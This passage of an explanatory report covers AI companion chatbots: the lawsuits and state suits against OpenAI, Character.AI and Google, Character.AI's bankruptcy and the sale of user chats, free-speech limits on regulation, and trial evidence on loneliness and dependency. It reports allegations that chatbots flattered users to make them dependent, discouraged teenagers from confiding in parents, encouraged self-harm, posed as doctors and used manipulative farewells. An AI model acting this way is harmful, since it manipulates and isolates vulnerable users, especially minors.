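The Raines' case, now one of many against OpenAI, is still open, and no jury has considered either account. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the Raines' suit, had filed a dozen cases against OpenAI in California with other lawyers before adding four more in October. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. In a press release, Tech Justice Law (2026) quotes a parent who says that because OpenAI may talk to children, "I can no longer talk to mine".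 Many of the cases filed before October now proceed together, so one judge can settle shared questions, such as which documents OpenAI must hand over, while each family keeps its own claim.

### Why suicide makes causation hard to prove

Courts long treated suicide as an independent act that broke the legal link between an earlier wrong and the death. Many now make exceptions, for instance where suicide was the danger that the defendant should have guarded against. The family still has to show that the product contributed to the death, and suicide seldom has one cause. A teenager may have been depressed, in trouble at school and cut off from friends before he opened the app, and nobody can observe what he would have done without it.

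In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, lawyers sometimes use statistics to deal with this problem. Let R be the risk of an injury among people who used a product, divided by the risk among otherwise similar people who did not. On simple assumptions, the probability that the product caused a particular user's injury is:

(R − 1) / R

If a companion raised the risk of suicide by half, R would be 1.5 and the probability that it caused a given user's suicide would be one in three. The usual standard in a civil case is more than 50%, so the product would have to more than double the risk. Researchers have not yet produced a reliable value of R for companions, and comparing users with non-users would be difficult because teenagers who are already unhappy are more likely to confide in a chatbot.

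Families can reply that many courts accept a product as a legal cause if it was a substantial factor in the death, even alongside others. They can also point to chat logs, which give juries a dated record of what the product did and how the person responded. Juries rarely have such a record in a drug case. If a chatbot told a boy not to talk to his mother and he then stopped talking to her, a jury might find the sequence convincing without any statistics. A defence lawyer would search the same logs for signs of distress that came earlier or had other causes.

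### The states' suits against OpenAI

States can avoid much of this difficulty by suing over what a company told the public. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits and use the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states may now consider many of the same claims.

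The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, particularly to parents, citing among other things the company's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. They also allege that the chatbot flatters users and imitates emotion to make them dependent, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told the chatbot, according to *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

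Under consumer-protection law, a state generally doesn't have to prove that a product caused a particular death. If a company tells parents that its chatbot is suitable for 13-year-olds while its own tests show that it often mishandles teenagers in crisis, the claim could mislead parents even if no child has been harmed. But a company could respond by promising less, and judges often dismiss vague statements such as "we take safety seriously" as mere advertising.

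The states also claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. Governments have used this theory against opioid makers with mixed results. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that the state had extended nuisance law too far.

The attorneys general want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Such orders could protect future users directly, while compensating one family protects them only indirectly. The states also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving AI, a demand that has little to do with companionship. OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the charge that the company overstated how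 well the protections work.

Google also faces a suit over its own assistant, Gemini. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported in November on allegations that Gemini had helped a 13-year-old girl plan to kill herself. In Garcia's case, Google's lawyers could argue that another company had made and distributed the app, but they can't make that argument about Gemini.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has moved more slowly. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, make money from engagement and use what people tell the chatbots. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published any findings yet. A similar study of social media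 and video companies began in December 2020 and did not produce a report until September 2024.

### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

A right to compensation is worth little if the company cannot pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, listing assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each, according to Reuters' *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026).

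Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that also cites "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Supporters of liability could take this as a sign that lawsuits put pressure on companies, though bankruptcy is a poor result for anyone still waiting for compensation.

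Under US law, a bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against the company. Injured users have to submit claims alongside its other creditors, and lenders whose loans are secured by its assets usually get paid first. States can generally continue suits that enforce laws protecting the public, but they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy case. Kentucky is suing the company over allegations that the chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves, and Pennsylvania is suing it over allegations that they posed as doctors.

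The auction brought in more than the opening bids. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the Character.AI Team says that Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth over $32 million. Of this, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the technology and some of Character.AI's legal claims for its original offer of $20 million. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

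Suppose $35 million remains after legal costs and secured debts, and the other creditors have valid claims totaling $70 million. Each would receive half of what they are owed, so a family with a $4 million claim would get $2 million. If other injured users proved another $70 million in claims, that family would get only $1 million. The family also might not be able to pursue the new owner, because a bankruptcy judge can allow a buyer to take assets free of most earlier claims. The auction announcement doesn't mention people with injury claims.

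Insurance might cover part of the shortfall, and so might Google, which is not bankrupt. This makes Conway's ruling on aiding and abetting more valuable to future claimants than it seemed in 2025, provided other judges agree with it. Other creditors could also try to recover settlement money that Character.AI itself paid to families within the 90 days before its bankruptcy filing. Payments from Google would probably not carry that risk.

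### What happens to users' chats

Character.AI's users also have a stake in its bankruptcy sale, because their conversations are among the company's assets. The company argued that its privacy policy allowed it to transfer them, according to the anoni.net community's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Before the auction, Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the chats of 2.1 million minors were at stake. A Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies appointed an independent privacy ombudsman on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction.

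The objections may have had some effect. Under the terms announced on 2 December, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. It will receive adults' accounts, characters and chat histories, which the company says is so that people can keep using them. Before the auction, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the purchase depended on a court order allowing the transfer without asking users again. A company that users have never heard of may therefore hold two years of an adult's private conversations with a character, or those of a 15-year-old who convinced the app that he was an adult.

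Keeping minors' accounts out of the sale doesn't remove what the models may have learned from their chats. Character.AI acknowledges training on users' interactions, and the sale includes the models. The states asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data and any models trained on it. Jones cites a 2022 precedent in which the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms built from data its Kurbo app had collected from young children. A similar order here could destroy much of what Smirks and Pangs is paying for and reduce the money available to creditors, including injured users.

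Deleting the minors' chats could hurt families too. A parent who discovers next year that her son spent months confiding in a character would need those messages to prove what it wrote to him. The auction announcement doesn't cover what will happen to the chats that stay behind. Shannon could protect both interests by ordering Character.AI to keep the chats under seal, for use only in injury claims, and to delete them once the deadline for those claims has passed.

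## The view that broad mandates do more harm than good

Critics of broad mandates mostly accept that some chatbots have harmed teenagers, but they expect such rules to cause more harm than they prevent. Some argue that the rules violate freedom of speech. Others fear that teenagers will lose tutors, search tools and private support, or that governments will decide what relationships adults may have with software. Each argument can succeed without the others. For example, a court could strike down New York's law on free speech grounds even if it protected every child in the state.

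### Whether chatbot replies are protected speech

Someone has to read a reply to tell whether it breaks New York's ban on flattery and personal opinions, so critics argue that the state is regulating content. The free-speech group FIRE and several trade groups take this view. American Innovators Network, for example, told California legislators that a proposed ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies was too vague and might violate the First Amendment, according to *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill parallel to Adam's Law.

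The analysis quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who points out that an AI has no more right to free speech than a toaster does. But he adds that restricting an AI's output might still violate the rights of human beings, including people who want to read it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to submit a written request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who would receive it, not those of its foreign publishers. By the same reasoning, a user could have a right to read a chatbot's reply even if no human wrote it.

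*Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, a 2023 article by the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects AI output, largely because of users' rights. The committee's staff quote the article's remark that AI programs have no self to express, but leave out this main conclusion.

The staff maintain that a state may stop an AI that is "operating on its own" unless an authoritative court rules otherwise. They add that the bill covers only abhorrent content that a human adult would probably be liable for saying to a child. That is a good answer for replies that encourage self-harm but not for excessive praise, because a teacher who overpraises an essay breaks no law. Judge Conway's ruling in the Garcia case left the question open.

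### How strictly a court would review the rules

If an AI companion's replies are protected speech, the outcome depends on which of three tests a judge applies. Strict scrutiny usually applies to rules about content. It requires the state to show that it has a compelling goal and that no less restrictive rule would achieve it, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, the goal need only be important, and the rule must not burden much more speech than necessary. Rational-basis review applies to ordinary business regulation and requires only a reasonable link to a legitimate goal, so laws nearly always pass.

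Critics rely most on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The majority applied strict scrutiny because minors have free-speech rights and a state can't invent a new category of forbidden speech for them. The law failed that test because California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and small increases in aggression, and the state had not restricted violent cartoons.

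The evidence on companions may have the same weakness. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) reports little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, though a growing number of studies find a correlation. A state could reply that companions, unlike video games in 2011, can remember personal details such as a user's quarrel with her mother. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Brown* but not the reasoning, warned his colleagues against assuming that new technology is just like older technology.

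States prefer to rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas had required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny, because minors have no right to such material and the burden on adults was incidental. Friendship and flattery aren't obscene, so *Paxton* helps states keep minors out of sexual role-play much more than it helps them stop a chatbot from calling itself a friend.

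The table shows how a court might sort some of the rules if it decided that replies were protected speech.

| Rule | What matters to the court | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| New York's ban on flattery and personal opinions | It depends on what the reply says | Strict |
| California's default time limits | They apply whatever the reply says | Intermediate |
| Age checks for sexual role-play | Minors have no right to obscene material | Intermediate |
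| Colorado's ban on rewards at unpredictable intervals | It concerns a sales technique more than a message | Possibly rational basis |

New York's rule against AI companions claiming to be human is more likely to survive a court challenge than its rule on flattery, because states may stop companies from misleading customers. But the rule also covers fiction that misleads nobody, such as a companion playing a pirate who is afraid of the sea.

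The First Amendment also limits the notices a government can require from a company. Courts usually let states require plain facts about a product, so "You are talking to an AI" will probably survive a legal challenge. Contested health warnings are more likely to be struck down. A federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors about health effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). On 13 November, *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a similar challenge to New York's social media warnings.

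### Challenges in court

No company or trade group appears to have challenged a companion-chatbot law in court by early December 2026. Companies may be waiting for New York's regulations, or may not want to publicly defend chatbots that flatter children. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged a different kind of state law, suing Minnesota in July over its ban on software that makes fake nude images, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026).

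NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Snap and X, brought the closest cases. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the group sued in November to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a social media law. New York's chatbot law borrows its age-check rules from that act, but a win for NetChoice would not necessarily free chatbot operators from checking ages, because the chatbot law requires another reasonable method if those rules are not in effect. NetChoice is also suing Vermont over a law that imposes a duty of care based on how a website's design affects minors. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the law takes effect at the start of 2027. A ruling on that duty could matter a lot for Adam's Law.

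Several earlier rulings favour the critics. In February 2026, a court paused a Virginia law that set a default limit of one hour a day on social media for children under 16 (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*). California's two-hour limit on companions works similarly. In Arkansas, a judge blocked a ban on features that platforms know can be harmful because it restricted too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). Another Arkansas law made platforms strictly liable for practices that cause addictive behaviour in minors. A judge found that part probably too vague to enforce (Mealey's, *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors’ Social Media Access Law*, 2026).

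In the main ruling on the other side, a federal appeals court held that NetChoice had not shown that the addictive social media feeds California restricts are expressive speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. If choosing which posts to show isn't expression, choosing when to send a notification probably isn't either. A chatbot's reply is harder to treat this way because it consists of words. These precedents make rules about rewards, notifications and data look fairly safe, but New York's rules about opinions and flattery look vulnerable.

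### What teenagers could lose

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that broad rules would cut teenagers off from help. Ambrose, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, starts with the shortage of mental-health professionals, which affects more than 122 million Americans. A chatbot is available at night, costs little and doesn't pass conversations on to anyone at school. Some teenagers ask one about sexuality, health or a relationship because they feel unsafe raising these subjects at home. "Talk to a trusted adult" may be bad advice for a gay 15-year-old if the only adults he knows well are parents who would throw him out.

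Politicians who want regulation share some of this concern. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's 2025 bill, he called the behaviour it targeted abhorrent but warned that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors.

That 15-year-old would lose more under some laws than others. The GUARD Act could take away any chatbot that regularly responds to his feelings. In New York, he could still ask a chatbot whether what he feels is normal and get a direct, kind answer, but it could not draw on that conversation the next day. Connecticut's law would let him keep a companion that remembers their past conversations.

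In a memorandum dated 9 May 2026, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State warns that the New York bill "would effectively ban minors" from essential online tools. For example, it says, a shopping assistant that writes "I found three options for you" would break a ban on first-person pronouns.

The January draft, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), contained such a ban but exempted chatbots offered solely for customer service or for information about a company's products. An ordinary shop's chatbot could therefore have kept using "I". The ban would have applied to a general-purpose assistant, even when someone used it for shopping. Legislators then dropped the ban, so the final text allows either kind of chatbot to use the sentence. The memorandum's other examples have mixed results.

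| Example in the memorandum | January draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant: "I found three options for you." | Exempt if it only helps with shopping | Lawful |
| Any chatbot: "How can I help you today?" | Unlawful because of "I", but not an emotional question | Lawful |
| Tutor: "I think you did a great job on that answer." | Unlawful | Probably unlawful as a personal opinion |
| Mental-health check-in: "How are you feeling?" | Unlawful if unprompted | Unlawful if unprompted |

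The tutor might qualify for the exemption for research or technical assistance, but only if it can't discuss anything else. The check-in tool doesn't clearly qualify for any exemption. Even if a school bought it to ask pupils how they are feeling, it would have to wait for a withdrawn pupil to raise the subject, although a school counsellor could ask her directly.

The final law doesn't ban minors from these tools, but an operator might, because a ban is a cheap way to avoid the law's penalties. The social network Bluesky made a similar choice in August 2025, when the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-verification law for social media. Bluesky blocked the whole state instead of checking every user's age. The Business Council argues that poorer pupils would lose most, because they use AI in place of private tutors. But companies have strong reasons to keep future customers, and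 the largest can afford a separate version for teenagers. The risk of a ban is greater with small educational products.

Ambrose also criticises New York for targeting flattery, but quotes the January draft without its qualifier, which limited it to replies that put flattery "over the user's safety". By August, when Ambrose's report came out, legislators had passed a version without those words. The criticism was unfair to the draft Ambrose quoted but fits the law Hochul later signed.

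Ambrose cites a study in *Science* showing that people prefer sycophantic models even when these give bad advice, and concludes that users want affirming language in a safe system. The California committee cites what appears to be the same study to argue for regulation, because the study found that a single conversation with such a model made people less willing to repair a quarrel. Both descriptions can be true, but a 13-year-old's preference for a model that gives bad advice is a poor reason to provide her with one.

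### The freedom of adults

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain people to protect others, but not merely for their own good. He excluded children from this principle, but rules for minors also affect adults. In New York, an adult who refuses an age check will get the teenagers' version. Some groups would go further, including Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group that asked California to apply its bill to users of all ages.

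Many adults who love a chatbot know what it is. In January 2025 Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* profiled a 28-year-old woman, called Ayrin in the article, who had made ChatGPT her boyfriend. She said she did not believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were. The woman in Chen and Hiniker's study whose companion recommended a restaurant also knew what hers was. It is hard to say what entitles a legislator to object when someone understands the facts, hurts nobody and likes the result.

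The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). Danaher argues that people judge whether a friend cares about them by how the friend behaves, because they can't inspect anyone's inner life, so a machine that consistently behaved like a friend should count as one. Even if that friendship fell short of the best kind, it could still be useful and pleasant, as many human friendships are. By contrast, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that owners benefit much from a robot pet only if they deceive themselves about what it is, and that encouraging this is wrong. Ayrin's account is evidence against Sparrow's claim about self-deception, though people can know something on reflection and still lose sight of it at other times.

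Joel Feinberg's distinction between two kinds of paternalism is more useful to a legislator than the definition of friendship. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, which overrides a competent adult's free choice. He accepted soft paternalism, which intervenes only when ignorance, pressure or impairment means that the choice isn't really the person's own.

Banning AI companions for adults would be hard paternalism, but a rule against chatbots manipulating users who say goodbye would be soft paternalism at most. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, most people who stayed had repeated that they wanted to leave. Anyone who cares about these users' autonomy should want the chatbot to let them leave.

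Supporters of regulation argue that companies build products to weaken the judgement that this freedom depends on. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) takes a similar view and warns that companions may erode adults' social skills. An isolated adult may choose a companion only because she has nobody else, but taking it away would not give her human company.

Operators, too, can override an adult's choice. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who felt attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. A rule requiring notice before such changes would restrict companies but give adults more control over relationships they chose.

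### Who makes these arguments

Many organisations that oppose mandates have a financial interest in the outcome. NetChoice sues on behalf of companies that would have to comply, and technology companies including Google and Meta have helped fund ITIF. Ambrose wants laws to distinguish purpose-built companions from general-purpose assistants such as Gemini, and McQue found technology companies seeking similar exemptions for key products. The distinction is also hard to reconcile with Ambrose's case for access, which counts people who confide in general-purpose assistants among those who benefit.

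Supporters of regulation have interests as well. Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members bring injury claims, asked legislators to add a general duty of care. Common Sense Media worked with OpenAI on the abandoned ballot measure. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) praised the New York bill for being written by legislators, the attorney general and advocates, "not by the industry it regulates". An interest is a good reason to check a claim. The Business Council's shopping example failed when checked, but its example of the mental-health check-in held up.

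### What the critics propose instead

Most of these critics support some rules. Ambrose supports several narrow mandates, including protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts, labels on paid content, and a requirement that chatbots acting as teachers or therapists report abuse. Ambrose also praises a Utah law that involves licensed therapists in developing mental-health chatbots. These rules address fairly specific problems and don't regulate ordinary conversation.

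It is hard to decide when a harm is documented well enough to justify a rule. If legislators wait for proof that a design feature causes harm across the population, a child who is 13 today may be an adult before they act. Ambrose asks Congress to fund more research, which would help, but researchers also need operators to share data.

For most other problems, Ambrose wants companies to agree on shared standards, building on steps such as Meta's rule that teenagers need a parent's approval to use AI characters. Supporters of mandates answer that companies have dropped voluntary promises before. Customers would not necessarily enforce such standards either, since the most effective manipulative farewell did not measurably put them off.

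Critics also favour teaching children how chatbots work and how attachment to one can develop. This could help a 12-year-old who thinks a character is alive, but it would do less for someone like Ayrin, who already knew her companion was software. Ambrose accepts that younger teenagers can't yet weigh long-term consequences well and expects parents to do so for them.

The critics' main alternative is therefore parental control. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced the CHATBOT Act in April 2026. It would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) also promises "safe design choices", so the bill would not leave everything to families. Ambrose would add an optional setting, which parents would turn on once per device, that identifies the user as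 a minor to every app and website. Adults would not have to prove their age.

Parents know their own children, and a limit that suits one 14-year-old may be pointless for another. But controls work only if parents know what to control. According to Garcia's complaint, even her son's therapist did not know about the app. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the state's bill, argues that parents can't realistically keep up with every new control, so protective settings should be on by default.

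Parental control also conflicts with the critics' own argument about private support. Ambrose objects to the CHATBOT Act's provision for logs of children's conversations because some parents don't have their children's best interests in mind. The same parents could use a time limit or an off switch against a child. For the 15-year-old who can't talk to his family, a law that gives his parents control over the chatbot could be worse than one that makes it forget earlier conversations.

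## Do companions harm their users, and which users?

The four views of operators' duties depend on different facts. Keeping companion features from minors is justified only if the relationship itself harms a substantial share of young users, even when no single reply is dangerous. The case against broad mandates depends on most users coming to little harm and a fair number benefiting. A duty of care makes sense even if only some users suffer serious harm that an operator could foresee and cheaply prevent. A family suing a company needs to show only what the product did to one person.

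A finding that companions have no effect on the average user would weaken the case for a ban but barely change the case for liability. So far, there is fairly good evidence that talking to a companion briefly eases loneliness. The evidence that heavy use lowers wellbeing over months is much weaker, and researchers know very little about lasting effects on teenagers.

### What each kind of evidence can show

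| Evidence, from weakest to strongest on cause | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports, including court complaints | That a type of harm or benefit may be possible | Nobody knows how common it is, or what would have happened without the chatbot |
| Surveys and interviews | Who uses companions and how they feel | They rarely separate cause from effect |
| Usage logs | What users and chatbots actually wrote | They seldom record the rest of a user's life |
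| Randomised trials | Whether the chatbot caused a change | They are short, and too small to catch rare harms |

Another problem with interviews and surveys is that people misremember how they felt, and a single interview cannot capture long-term effects, as *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) points out. A randomised trial assigns the chatbot by chance, so the groups should be similar at the start and later differences between them probably come from the chatbot.

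But trials are bad at finding rare harms, so a reassuring trial and a case report of a catastrophe can both be right. If none of a trial's 1,000 participants has a psychiatric emergency, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by a standard rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of participants. In an app with ten million users, that rate would mean 30,000 people.

### How companions can look harmful without doing harm

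Surveys often find that companion users are lonelier than other people. This could be because lonely people are more likely to use companions, not because companions make people lonely. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 teenagers, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely teenagers use a companion, as do a tenth of the others, and the companion has no effect on anyone. About 56% of users would still be lonely, compared with about 12% of non-users.

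| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a companion | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Don't use one | 100 | 720 | 12% |

A survey of this town would find users more than four times as likely as non-users to be lonely, although the companion harmed nobody. If the companion had ended loneliness for 20 of the lonely users, 44% of users would still be lonely, and it would still look harmful even though it had helped.

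Real teenagers differ in this way too, as Common Sense Media's March survey found. Surveying the same people twice helps, because researchers can adjust for how lonely each person was at the start. But if a girl's friends drop her between the two surveys, she may become unhappier and use her companion more, and the data will look as if the companion made her unhappy.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

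The trial people cite most often in this debate is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. OpenAI employed four of the eleven authors. The trial followed 981 adults who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day.

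The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, one for each combination of communication method and conversation type. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice, or spoke to a more expressive one. Some could talk about anything, while others received a daily prompt that was either personal (such as reflecting on what they were grateful for) or impersonal (such as discussing history and technology). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control or that disrupts their lives.

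The assigned conditions made only small differences. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but somewhat less dependent. People who used voice seemed to do better than those who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. These results don't support the idea that an expressive voice or a personal topic is dangerous in itself.

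The better-known finding is that, in every condition, participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so for this finding the trial is no better at ruling out reverse causation than a survey that follows people for a month.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but either change might have happened without the chatbot. Average use was a little over five minutes a day, so the results are weak evidence about people who talk to a character for hours into the night.

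### Trials with other comparison groups

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British trial that varied the warmth of the chatbot itself. The researchers added a fixed pattern to the internal calculations of Llama 3.1, an openly available model. They varied the pattern's strength to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to acting very eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each, and the participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

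In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the novelty had worn off and the gap was 4 points. Attachment lasted longer. People assigned to a warm version felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

After four weeks of short chats, adults who used a warm chatbot had almost the same emotional health, on average, as those who used a cold one. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. People who discussed emotional subjects ended up very slightly worse off than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

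Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they call dependency. One more person developed it for every 23 given a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The term "dependency" overstates how serious this was, because it refers to two trends in questionnaire answers over a month, not a clinical diagnosis. Still, the result fits what supporters of a duty of care fear, because a design choice made attachment more likely without improving anyone's health.

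In this trial, attachment peaked with a moderately warm version of the model, and the typical model released in 2025 was nearly as warm. A law that stopped only the most gushing replies might therefore miss the style that produces the most attachment. Letting the model remember earlier chats mostly had no effect, which is a reason not to expect too much from the limits on memory in New York's and California's new laws, though the participants were adults and the chats were short.

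Smaller trials also found little average effect when they compared companions with an activity unrelated to AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 people either talk to a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, though participants who saw it as more human reported that it influenced their dealings with friends and family more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks later, the word games were found to be more habit-forming than the companion. The trial was small enough that it could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

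The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial its researchers ran with 296 students in their first term. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some talked to a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did.

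### Evidence that companions help

The strongest evidence that companions benefit users comes from experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one, participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes on an activity.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
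| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot and the human stranger brought the same relief, while the change after YouTube was not statistically significant. Each group had only 32 to 58 people, so this experiment can't show that a chatbot is as good as a person.

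A bigger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested what produced the relief. Every participant used GPT-4, but the model was given different instructions for different groups. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1, while a bot that could only help with grammar, sums and unit conversions did not reduce it. Participants felt far more "heard" by the companion than by the assistant, and this explained more of the difference in loneliness than how competent the chatbot seemed. The result supports those who defend warm chatbots, at least for the first 15 minutes of use.

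De Freitas and colleagues also ran a seven-day trial in which 314 people completed a daily 15-minute chat and 362 others only reported how lonely they were. Loneliness fell by an average of about 6 points during each chat, from 36.6 to 30.7. Over the week, though, it fell by only about a point a day in both groups, so most of the relief from each chat had evidently gone by the next day.

The timing of the measurements helps to reconcile the results. De Freitas's team asked people how they felt minutes after a chat, and they felt better. Trials that asked after weeks found little or no lasting change. Kirk's participants also felt better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, but that effect faded over the month. Temporary relief still has value, and people use music and television for the same purpose. It is a much smaller benefit than a cure for loneliness, though, and someone who needs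 it every evening may come to depend on the chatbot.

A chatbot built to improve wellbeing may help more. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, the app that never used manipulative farewells in the earlier audit. Students used it on 3.5 days a week on average, although the trial required only two. Those with access improved more on several measures, including loneliness, than those on a waiting list. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites similar gains from structured mental-health chatbots, especially for people who are lonelier or have less support. Comparisons with a waiting list tend to exaggerate a treatment's benefit, because people expect to feel better once they receive something. The trial is also weaker evidence about apps that sell romance by subscription than about Flourish itself.

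The most striking claim of benefit comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published by Bethanie Maples and colleagues in 2024. The students were lonelier than typical students, yet felt well supported. Thirty of them, about 3%, said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

If even a third of those 30 were right, the app did something very important for ten people. But the survey covered people who were still using Replika, and anyone it had upset or failed would probably have left. De Freitas and colleagues raise the same concern about selection. There is also no way to know whether the thoughts would have passed anyway, or whether calling a friend would have worked as well. Court complaints about deaths have the same weakness, so anyone who treats them as evidence of possible harm should also treat these 30 accounts as evidence of possible benefit.

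### What surveys of companion users add

Most trials give a chatbot to people who may never have wanted one, so researchers have to use surveys to learn about people who chose a companion. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also shared their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages.

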